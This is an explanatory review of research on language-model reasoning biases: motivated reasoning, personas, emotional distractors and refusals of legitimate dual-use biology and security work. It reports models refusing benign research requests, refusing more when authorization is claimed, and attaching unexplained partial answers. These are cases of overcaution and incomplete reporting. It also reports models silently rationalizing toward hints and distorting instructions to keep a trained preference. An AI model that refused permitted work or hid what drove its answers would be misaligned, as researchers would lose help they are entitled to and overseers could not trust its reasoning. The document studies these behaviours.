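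A published direction is therefore weaker evidence of what is true than of what one study found. A model may reason well from the description and still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the published direction. However, a skewed answer key can't by itself explain why the models differ so much, because Lee and colleagues marked them all against the same key.

### Repeating political experiments on models

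Motivated reasoning requires a conclusion that the reasoner wants to reach, so a slant in what a model has learned does not qualify on its own. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested for motivated reasoning in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* by repeating four political experiments on ten models, with 3,574 attempted responses per model.

In one of the original experiments, people read about an American energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Those who were told which parties backed the law and that they would later have to justify their own party affiliation moved towards their party's position. Asking people to justify their opinion of the law instead did not have this effect. The other experiments covered fracking, carbon nanotubes, oil drilling, immigration, taxes and education.

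Pate and colleagues checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support did the same for the models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the conditions rank in the same order for people and a model, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Only three of the 22 values they could calculate were positive and statistically significant, and none indicated a strong match.

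They could not calculate the other 18 values because the model gave no answer more than 10 percent of the time in at least one condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded that limit in all four experiments. How often models failed to answer depended on the prompt. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt mentioned justifying a party affiliation. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, six models often gave no opinion when they had seen no arguments for or against the policy.

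Some answers may have been missing because Pate and colleagues limited the length of responses, not because the models refused. In their early tests, models with built-in reasoning often failed to answer under a tighter limit. When they asked five models without built-in reasoning to explain their answers, far fewer answers were missing, but the models still didn't follow the human pattern.

The mismatch is weak evidence that models don't engage in motivated reasoning. A model has no party affiliation, so telling it to justify one gives it nothing to defend. These experiments also measured opinions, which have no correct answer, so they can't show whether motivation causes mistakes.

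### Giving a model a political identity

Dash and colleagues reported the opposite result in their 2025 paper, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. They prompted models to adopt personas, which are characters with traits such as a political affiliation or gender. A persona gives a model a loyalty that it ordinarily lacks. The model was also trained on a great deal of text about how Democrats and Republicans argue, so it can predict what such a character would conclude.

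A language model playing a partisan may have an internal representation of partisanship to draw on. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the activity of Llama 3.1 8B as the model read tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier correctly matched them to their parties 94.5 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the model uses the same representation when it plays a partisan.

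A persona can also lower accuracy because the model acts out a stereotype of the character's abilities. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, assigned 19 identities to ChatGPT-3.5 and tested it on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. It scored 33 percent lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. Refusals to answer made up 58 percent of its errors in the disabled role, often because the character supposedly couldn't do mathematics. It also did better on ethics questions as an Obama supporter than as a Trump supporter.

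One of the prompts told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", so a model that gave a wrong answer in character was arguably following instructions, although its idea of the character was prejudiced. GPT-4 Turbo was less affected, but its accuracy still dropped on at least one set of questions for 42 percent of the personas.

Miao and colleagues used a subtler prompt with AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which analysed the same immigration data as the 42 human teams. The prompt stated a belief for or against immigration in one short paragraph and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. The estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 2.0 percentage points, which is 72 percent of the gap between the human teams.

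The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when the agents chose which analysis to report. When basic analyses showed that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated this as a consistent finding. An agent with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Dawson and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their selection-task results, which was that people look for support for a claim they welcome and for evidence against one they don't.

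The real data may support several defensible answers, so the assigned beliefs changed judgements there but did not necessarily cause errors. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to support for welfare, which made the correct answer zero. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points, so in this case the assigned beliefs did produce errors.

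These errors would be hard for a reader to spot. Another model checked the agents' reports on this question and three others for serious methodological flaws, and 86 percent passed.

An assigned identity doesn't always make a model behave like a person. Pate and colleagues repeated their experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes with personas that included a political party, and the models' answers still didn't follow the human pattern. Party was only one of ten traits in those personas, which also covered age, income and education. Miao and colleagues instead gave the agent a single belief about the question it had to study, which probably made its role much clearer.

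### Reasoning that defends a fixed answer

When a model has settled on an answer in advance, its chain of thought may read like an honest attempt at the problem. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this in the internal activity of three small models. They asked each multiple-choice question once on its own and once with a hint, such as a statement that an expert had chosen A. There were three common outcomes:

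| Answer without the hint | Answer with a hint that says A | Mirtaheri and Belkin's label |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | Motivated |
| B | B | Resistant |
| A | A | Aligned |

Someone who sees only the hinted version can't easily tell motivated answers from aligned ones, because both agree with the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin analysed only cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint. They trained probes, small programs that predict something from a model's internal activity, to identify the motivated answers.

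Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether the hint would change its answer. Given one case in which the answer would change and one in which it wouldn't, they correctly identified which was which 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At this stage, they distinguished motivated from aligned answers about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning was complete did better.

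Other probes predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen 3 8B on general-knowledge questions, one of these probes was 99 percent accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95 percent accurate near the end. The model seemed to return to the hint as it approached its answer, though it never mentioned the hint.

"Motivated" may be too strong a word, because the probes might be detecting the model's uncertainty about the question rather than a plan to defend the hint. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that is unsure of an answer has reason to defer to it. The models resisted hints most on algebra problems, where they could work out the answer, and followed them more on common-sense questions. None of the hints appealed to political loyalty, so the study's method could be used to look for political rationalisation, but its results don't show how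 common it is.

### Association, imitation or preference?

Learned associations can explain the results from PRIME even if the models have no motive to favor a particular answer. Text about nurses more often mentions women, and a model that has lost track of the clues may choose the more familiar pairing. Associations probably also explain part of the economic lean, because two Qwen models had it before their developers trained them to follow instructions.

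The same model argues for opposite conclusions when researchers assign it different personas, which imitation explains better than a settled view in the model does. If a distortion disappears when the persona is removed, it is evidence about the role rather than the model's own views.

A preference created by training should instead persist when instructions contradict it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models rewarded for one kind of choice kept making it when instructed to do the opposite, and increasingly distorted those instructions to justify it.

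Training might also have given some models a political preference. In Lee and colleagues' study, the gap for Qwen 3 8B grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points after instruction training. But its overall accuracy rose too, so the training may only have made it better at using associations it already had. Showing models a worked example with a free-market result did not reliably remove the lean, which fits either explanation.

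## Do irrelevant emotional details change moral and rule-based decisions?

Irrelevant emotional details rarely change a model's decision when explicit rules settle the case, but they can greatly change its moral judgements. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, moving stories had almost no effect on eight models. In the other, a short description of an unpleasant experience shifted some models' moral answers by tens of percentage points. Much of the conflict is due to the studies using different kinds of question and making different comparisons.

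### Hardship stories and fixed rules

In the mortgage case from Chun and Elkins, the applicant's credit score is too low, so the right decision is to deny the loan. Across the eight models, a hardship story raised approvals by an average of 0.4 percentage points compared with a neutral text of similar length, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other cases involved loans, hospital triage and appeals against university grades. Across all nine cases, approvals were 0.1 points lower with an emotional story than with a neutral text, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. Decisions differed in 2.9 percent of matched pairs, with 88 changing from denial to approval and 106 from approval to denial.

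Chun and Elkins express the effect as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

The formula gives more weight to differences near 0 or 100 percent. A rise from 40 to 50 percent has an h of 0.20, while a rise from 0 to 10 percent has an h of 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The models' h was 0.003, compared with the values of 0.3 to 0.8 that Chun and Elkins cite for people. The models approved about 35 percent of requests, so an h of 0.3 would mean a rise to about 50 percent, and an h of 0.8 a rise to about 74 percent.

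The comparison with people is loose, because the human figures come from other experiments. Many of those tested how wording affects people's choices between risky options, where no rule determines the answer. The closest match is a set of 48 studies of jurors who were told to disregard inadmissible evidence (h of 0.30 to 0.45). But inadmissible evidence can indicate guilt, so jurors have a better reason to be swayed by it than a loan officer does by a sad story.

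Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In one version the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the court and showed no remorse. When precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld it 100 and 96 percent of the time, respectively.

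These percentages are imprecise because only 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case. GPT-4o also received summaries of the longest documents, because the full texts were too long for it to process. The defendant's character had as little effect on the decisions of 91 law students given the same case as it had on GPT-4o's, so sympathy doesn't always sway people either.

### Removing the instruction to ignore the story

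In Chun and Elkins's main test, the prompt labelled the story inadmissible and told the models to ignore it. When they removed the label and the instruction, and called the story an "applicant statement", the story raised approvals by 1.0 point (95 percent confidence interval −2.5 to 4.6). In a harder test, they also deleted the rules against considering hardship and placed the story among the facts of the case, and the increase was 2.4 points (−1.1 to 5.8). Chun and Elkins call this negligible, but the interval includes increases of nearly 6 points.

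The models did change their decisions when Chun and Elkins inserted an order to approve regardless of the rules. Approvals rose from 34 to 85 percent.

They also tested five immigration cases, on matters such as filing deadlines and required wages. Emotional stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points (0.4 to 1.1), a small effect of little practical importance, though too consistent to be chance. Llama 3 8B's decisions changed the most, by 6.1 points. The most harrowing stories, about torture and persecution, accompanied a case about an asylum deadline and did not change any model's decisions.

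### Unpleasant scenes before moral questions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images, split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one pleasant text, you read the newspaper over coffee on a Saturday morning. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. Shaw and colleagues left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

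After each text came a moral question. Some were clear-cut choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Others asked whether an everyday act was good, acceptable or wrong. These are the average probabilities that three small models gave to the moral choice and to the verdict "wrong":

| | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral choice, Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
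| Moral choice, Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| Moral choice, Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| "Wrong", Gemma 3 4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| "Wrong", Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| "Wrong", Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |

Llama lost 30 points on clear-cut choices after an emotional text, the most striking result of its kind, but it also lost 21 points after a neutral one. If Shaw and colleagues had used the neutral texts as their baseline, as Chun and Elkins did, the effect would have been 9 points.

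Gemma's 48-point rise in "wrong" verdicts can't be explained this way, because neutral texts slightly lowered the figure. After an unpleasant text, Gemma called almost every act wrong, including ones it would otherwise have called good. A model that calls every act wrong is no longer distinguishing between acts, even where there is no agreed correct verdict.

Shaw and colleagues also used 250 longer dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Answers shifted by up to 28 points, but in no consistent direction. Unpleasant texts lowered the likelihood that Qwen3 4B blamed only the poster, from 55 percent without a text to 37 percent. Images had weaker effects than texts. On the clear-cut choices, unpleasant images lowered the probability of the moral choice by less than 3 points in all three models tested.

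GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, was almost unaffected on clear-cut choices. Its probability of choosing the moral option was 100 percent with no text, 99.7 percent after a neutral text and 98.6 percent after an unpleasant one. But its probability of calling an everyday act "wrong" rose from 55 percent with no text to 61 percent after a neutral text and 87 percent after an unpleasant one. On choices where both options broke a moral rule, its answers shifted by 10 to 11 points whether the text was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, so most of that shift came from adding any text at all.

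### Why the two studies differ

GPT-4.1's results suggest that the kind of question matters most. The same unpleasant texts barely affected its clear-cut choices but greatly affected its verdicts on everyday acts. The clear-cut choices came with no written rules, so an obvious answer may protect a model as well as a rule does. (The texts also appeared in different parts of the prompt for the two tasks, which may have contributed.)

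One of Chun and Elkins's tests suggests the same thing. A student had finished 40 percent of an assignment, and the rule required "substantial progress". Emotional stories raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, by 37 points in Grok 4.1 Fast and by 50 in Llama 3 8B. The average increase could be due to chance (interval −1.5 to 17.9), especially since it was the largest of many comparisons. Still, Llama 3 8B showed no average change in the main test, where the rules left no such room for interpretation.

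Model size explains less of the variation. Qwen3 32B changed little in both studies: unpleasant texts lowered its moral choices by 1.2 points compared with neutral ones, and hardship stories raised its approvals by 0.6 points. But Gemma 3 27B dropped 11 points on the clear-cut choices, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B dropped 2.

More capable models seem less affected by emotional details on a related test. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to descriptions of disputed acts, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". On an acceptability scale from 1 to 7, positive feelings raised Qwen3 8B's ratings by 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by 0.12 and 0.24, respectively.

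Differences in how much the models could reason before answering don't explain the conflict either. Shaw and colleagues made the models answer the shorter questions with a single letter, while Chun and Elkins also asked for the relevant facts and rules. But Chun and Elkins's answer format put the decision first, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to decide before it could explain. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3 4B reason before making clear-cut choices, it still chose the moral option 4 points less often with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones, about the same drop as without reasoning.

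In one case, Qwen's reasoning included the possibility that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood. This suggests that Qwen was predicting what someone in that situation would do rather than working out what was right. That is a fair reading of the prompt, which described events happening to "you" and then asked what you would do. Chun and Elkins's stories, by contrast, were about an applicant, and the model had the role of an official.

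The studies also measured different things. Shaw and colleagues recorded probabilities, while Chun and Elkins counted final decisions. Counting decisions can hide a fall in probability from 95 to 75 percent, because the most likely answer stays the same. However, Chun and Elkins ran each prompt 20 times with some randomness, so a large change in probability would have altered some decisions. Gemma's rise from 47 to nearly 100 percent must also have reversed many of its verdicts.

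### Telling a model to feel something

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in a model by either telling it to act as if it felt an emotion or adding a pattern for that emotion to its internal activity. Most of their tests used Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched on.

With no emotion induced, the model usually chose the option worth more on average. A 10 percent chance of $100, for example, is worth $10 on average, which is more than a certain $5. The model almost never gambled when told to feel fear, however good the odds, but when told to feel anger it gambled even if the certain sum was worth more. Changing its internal activity had smaller effects, and the model still took the odds into account.

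Emotion also changed the model's judgements of other people, mostly in the directions that psychologists have reported for humans. Anger led to harsher punishments in legal cases, and disgust led to stronger moral condemnation. Sadness made the model give away more money. Sadness and disgust made it reject more unfair offers, even though doing so left it with nothing. But neither anger nor sadness consistently made it rely more on stereotypes.

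Those changes in preference needn't be errors. Tak and colleagues also tested whether models' choices were consistent, for example whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Reasoning improved consistency, while induced emotion reduced it slightly, and stronger emotion reduced it more. But reasoning also made the models' choices more responsive to emotion.

This seems to conflict with Chun and Elkins's results, in which hardship stories had no clear effect on the decisions of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. R1's reasoning mentioned the story every time and then dismissed it as irrelevant. The results may differ because Tak and colleagues' prompts made emotion part of the task. When told to feel fear, Qwen3 8B began by noting that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human. In that case, a model that chose cautiously would be following instructions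 rather than reasoning badly.

Changing a model's internal activity avoids that problem but can create another. In one example, Qwen3 8B could no longer identify whether the task was to pick the better option or the worse one.

### When is a sad story irrelevant?

Unlike the stories in Chun and Elkins's main test, real hardship stories often contain evidence relevant to the decision, and that evidence can count against the person telling the story. For example, financial trouble makes a borrower a worse risk, but sympathy for the borrower favors approving the loan. A model could respond to both and show no overall change.

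Irrelevant emotional details are harder to separate from relevant ones in law. Chun and Elkins excluded immigration rules with broad exceptions, because a story of persecution can amount to a claim that an exception applies. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant never had criminal intent.

In Saim and Jiang's study, remorse made the models judge acts more acceptable, although other negative feelings generally had the opposite effect. Saim and Jiang treat the models' sensitivity to emotion as a departure from human judgement, because the four people they tested did not penalise negative feelings overall. Three of them rated acts as more acceptable when the person felt bad. Four people are too few to set a standard, but their ratings suggest that a person's feelings about an act can be part of what people judge.

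Chun and Elkins warn that ignoring emotional content may do harm in decisions about asylum, disability or end-of-life care, where compassion can be appropriate. A fairer test would state the same facts in both dry and moving language. If "the applicant lost her job in March" changed a decision as much as a vivid account of the same event, the model would be responding to the information. Emotion would be the more likely cause if only the vivid account changed the decision.

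## How reliable are safety-trained models on dual-use work?

Whether a safety-trained model will help with legitimate biology or security work depends heavily on the provider and the task, and can change from month to month. Researchers have mostly counted refusals rather than graded answers, so nobody seems to know whether the answers a model does give on these subjects are less accurate than its answers on neutral ones.

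Suppose a scientist developing an antivenom asks for help designing a protein that binds to a snake toxin. Instead of getting a good answer, the scientist may find that:

1. a filter blocks the request;
2. the system passes the request to another model, usually a less capable one;
3. the model itself refuses;
4. the model answers only part of the question; or
5. the model answers in full but makes a mistake.

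A block or a refusal is obvious, and so is a change of model if the system announces it. Partial answers and mistakes are harder to notice. A protocol with a missing step can look complete, and a scientist who has to ask for a number may not immediately recognize a wrong one. They may discover the problem only when an experiment fails, and may then blame the equipment.

### The same task with a riskier target

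*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes. In one set, the user asks for a protein that binds to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin that US regulations control (dual-use). The researchers sent each request to each model five times in May 2026.

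Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
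| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, measures how well a model separates risky requests from safe ones. It is the share of dual-use requests the model refused minus the share of benign requests it refused. Grok refused 81.7% of dual-use requests and 3.0% of benign ones, so it scored 0.787. A model that refused everything or nothing would score 0 because the two shares would be equal. Kimi refused about twice as many requests as Grok overall but scored close to 0 because it refused almost everything.

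Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not offset this by refusing more of them, and J fell by 65 percent. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. But J, like accuracy, can fall when a model only becomes more cautious. A model with a d′ of about 2 could refuse 84 percent of dual-use requests and 16 percent of benign ones, for a J of 0.68. With the same d′ and a stricter threshold, it could refuse 98 and 50 percent, for a J of 0.48. Opus 4.7 may therefore distinguish the two kinds of request as well as Opus 4.6 does.

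J also counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though Weidener and colleagues wrote these requests as legitimate research. They also wrote 15 requests with plainly harmful aims, which Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 percent of the time. Its low refusal rate on the dual-use requests could reflect lax safeguards or good judgment. To find out, experts would have to decide which requests deserved a refusal, and the study didn't include that step.

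How often the models refused depended on the task as well as the target. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a structure but 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. With borderline targets, they refused 35 percent of requests for data-processing scripts and all other requests.

### Refusals that may not come from the model

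Weidener and colleagues attribute much of the refusal they measured to how users access a model rather than to the model's reasoning. After they accounted for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others, though with so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 78. Of the 2,223 refusals from Claude models, 2,218 cited safety policy, and they seemed to follow a few standard templates.

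Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use request under four alternative sets of background instructions. Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing nothing to refusing 87 percent of requests when instructed to refuse if in doubt. A filter that screens requests separately from the model would explain Claude's consistency.

A second test shows how much a refusal rate can depend on the setup. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 542 biology prompts. The researchers think general users shouldn't get the information requested in 398 of them, and the other 144 were harmless. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30 percent of the risky prompts and answered about 98 percent or more of the harmless ones, although it refused almost everything in *RefusalBench*. The two tests used different prompts, but such a large gap suggests that something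 else differed too, perhaps the service that delivered the requests.

Most models answered at least 98 percent of the harmless prompts in *BioTIER*, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76 percent and Opus 4.7 answered 79 percent. The harmless prompts these two refused were mostly about subjects close to the risky ones, such as general virology.

Refusal rates can also change while a model's name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models a few weeks later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent. Its refusals had come from the model itself in the first test, but almost all came from a filter in the second. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67 to 52 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80 to 68 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's did not change. A laboratory could therefore have found the same model noticeably more or less helpful in July than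 in May.

### When the danger is in the data

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks on AI agents, which can open files and use software. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, and wrote 46 others that sound ordinary but have a hazard hidden in an attached file. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

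The agents refused 7 to 74 percent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of the hazardous ones, and nearly every agent refused the routine tasks more often. Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4 percent.

Wintermute and colleagues deliberately avoided alarming words in the hazardous tasks, while many of the routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen". The two sets aren't matched pairs, so the gap between them reflects how the researchers wrote the tasks as well as how the agents behaved. It doesn't mean that the agents preferred dangerous work. The results show that a filter can react to alarming words and miss a danger that is apparent only from the data.

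A refusal can do more damage in a multi-step task than in a conversation. A person can rephrase a question, but an agent that is refused at the sixth of ten steps may abandon the whole task. If a model refused 5 percent of steps, independently, and each refusal ended the task, only about 60 percent of ten-step tasks would finish (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### Does it help to say that you are authorised?

Computer security has the same problem, because people who defend a network have to discuss the methods that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

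The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. They refused 30.5 percent of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2 percent rate for the rest. They most often refused requests to secure a system's settings (43.8 percent) or analyse malware (34.3 percent).

Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without these words as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real requests by keyword instead of matching them in pairs, so those with sensitive words may also have asked for riskier things. The words were poor predictors of refusal on their own. Given one refused request and one answered request, a program that checked only for sensitive words and claims of authorisation identified the refused one 57 percent of the time. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning did so 83 percent of the time.

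The measured refusal rates are also too high. A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases, including warnings that something "could be misused". Such warnings can also appear in full answers. In a sample of 200 responses, the program counted 50 percent as refusals, while human readers counted 35 percent.

Stating authorisation didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which users said they were on the defending team, were taking part in the competition or had permission, compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. The refusal rate was 50 percent when such a request also contained a sensitive word, but the overall figures imply that there were only about ten of these.

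Removing the statement of authorisation from these requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. However, Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If they retested only those, some of the fall would have happened without any rewriting.

*RefusalBench* tested newer models more cleanly. When the background instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on 12 benign requests rose from 42 to 62 percent, and Opus 4.7's rose from 92 to 100 percent.

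Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them. Anyone can type such a claim, so a model can reasonably give it little weight. But the claim should count against the user only if people with bad intentions make it more often than honest people do.

### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

One response to uncertainty about users' intentions is to make the answer itself safe. OpenAI introduced this method, called safe completion, with GPT-5 in 2025. Older safety training taught models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the response instead. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

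r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the response is and s is how safe it is, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A refusal that suggests an alternative might score 0.2 and 1.0, which also gives 0.2. An explanation of the general principles that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.6. The training therefore favours the explanation.

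One argument for giving a general explanation instead of refusing is that a model usually can't tell a student from an attacker, and a general explanation helps the student without giving the attacker much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful on dual-use requests than o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse harmful requests.

However, safe completion is designed to give partial answers, which can mislead users unless the model states what it has left out. The method also can't help with requests that a filter blocks.

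Weidener and colleagues found that models from many companies gave partial answers to dual-use requests. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the requests but gave hedged, incomplete answers to at least 10 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 64 percent of requests and answered only 16 percent in full.

Fewer than a third of the nine models' partial answers (175 of 540) included a reason related to safety. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as missing information. The study defined a partial answer as one with explicit hedging, so it may have counted an answer that omitted a step without hedging as complete.

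### Checking who is asking

Under verified access, an organisation proves its identity and purpose to the developer, rather than to the model in conversation, and the developer then relaxes some restrictions for its staff. Marshall and colleagues recommend three levels of access. Developers would withhold a small set of the most dangerous information from everyone except approved safety testers. Scientists whose institutions oversee their work could get dual-use information, and anyone could get the rest.

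A verified account is much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt, and it lets a developer set different thresholds for vaccine researchers and anonymous strangers. But people can share their credentials, institutions vary in how well they supervise research, and verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their intentions. Requiring an institutional affiliation would also exclude independent researchers.

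Anthropic already runs two such programmes. Its Cyber Verification Program is for people doing defensive security work, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to some Claude models with looser biology restrictions. Neither is a general exemption, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the cyber programme doesn't currently cover the newer Opus 5.5.

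### The rules for Claude Fable

Anthropic's rules for its Fable models combine filters, model switching and verified access. When the company released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise filter in August. In the company's tests, the filter reduced the number of biology requests that switched to another model by about 85 percent. Fable can now interpret laboratory results and answer most health and educational questions.

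Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Automated filters check every request, and these subjects can trigger a switch:

| Subject | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|
| Much dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 |
| Offensive security techniques | Opus 4.8 |
| Some work on developing advanced language models | Opus 5 |

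Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch and show which model answered. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may refuse as well. No model answers attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning.

The filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless. Software that uses Claude directly switches models only if its developer has set this up. Otherwise, a blocked request returns the status code that normally means success, plus a field explaining why the model stopped. A program that doesn't check that field could treat the request as finished.

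Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. It says Fable can help with routine cybersecurity tasks, but that users should expect frequent switches.

### Is the cost worth paying?

Developers argue that refusing some legitimate work is acceptable if it prevents rare but severe harm. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and that skilled attackers can disguise their work as ordinary research. Legitimate research does overlap with dangerous work. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic also says that without a broad filter, it would have had to delay the model's release for everyone by weeks or months.

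Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how much its mistakes cost and how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose it wrongly blocks a million requests a year at an average cost of $10 each, for a total of $10 million. The filter is worth that cost if it reduces the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, which prevents $20 million of expected damage, but not if it reduces the chance by only 1 in 500,000, which prevents $2 million. Nobody can measure probabilities this small with much confidence, and the cost of delaying a new medicine is also hard to measure.

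Some evidence of attempted misuse comes from Anthropic, which says it stopped activity that could have supported biological weapons (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards are necessary, but it is also one of the few organisations able to see such activity.

How much a filter helps also depends on what other models will answer. In *BioTIER*, the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. Someone Claude refuses can ask another model, so a strict filter mainly limits access to abilities that the permissive models lack. Campbell and colleagues similarly object that attackers can choose unrestricted tools, while defenders often have to use the ones their employers approve.

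A refusal of this kind is a policy decision, like the decision in Tetlock's insurance experiment not to use accurate fire statistics. The refusal doesn't imply any mistake about the science.

### Are the answers correct?

Models can reason well about a sensitive subject. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the attack effectively halves its key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery prevented harm.

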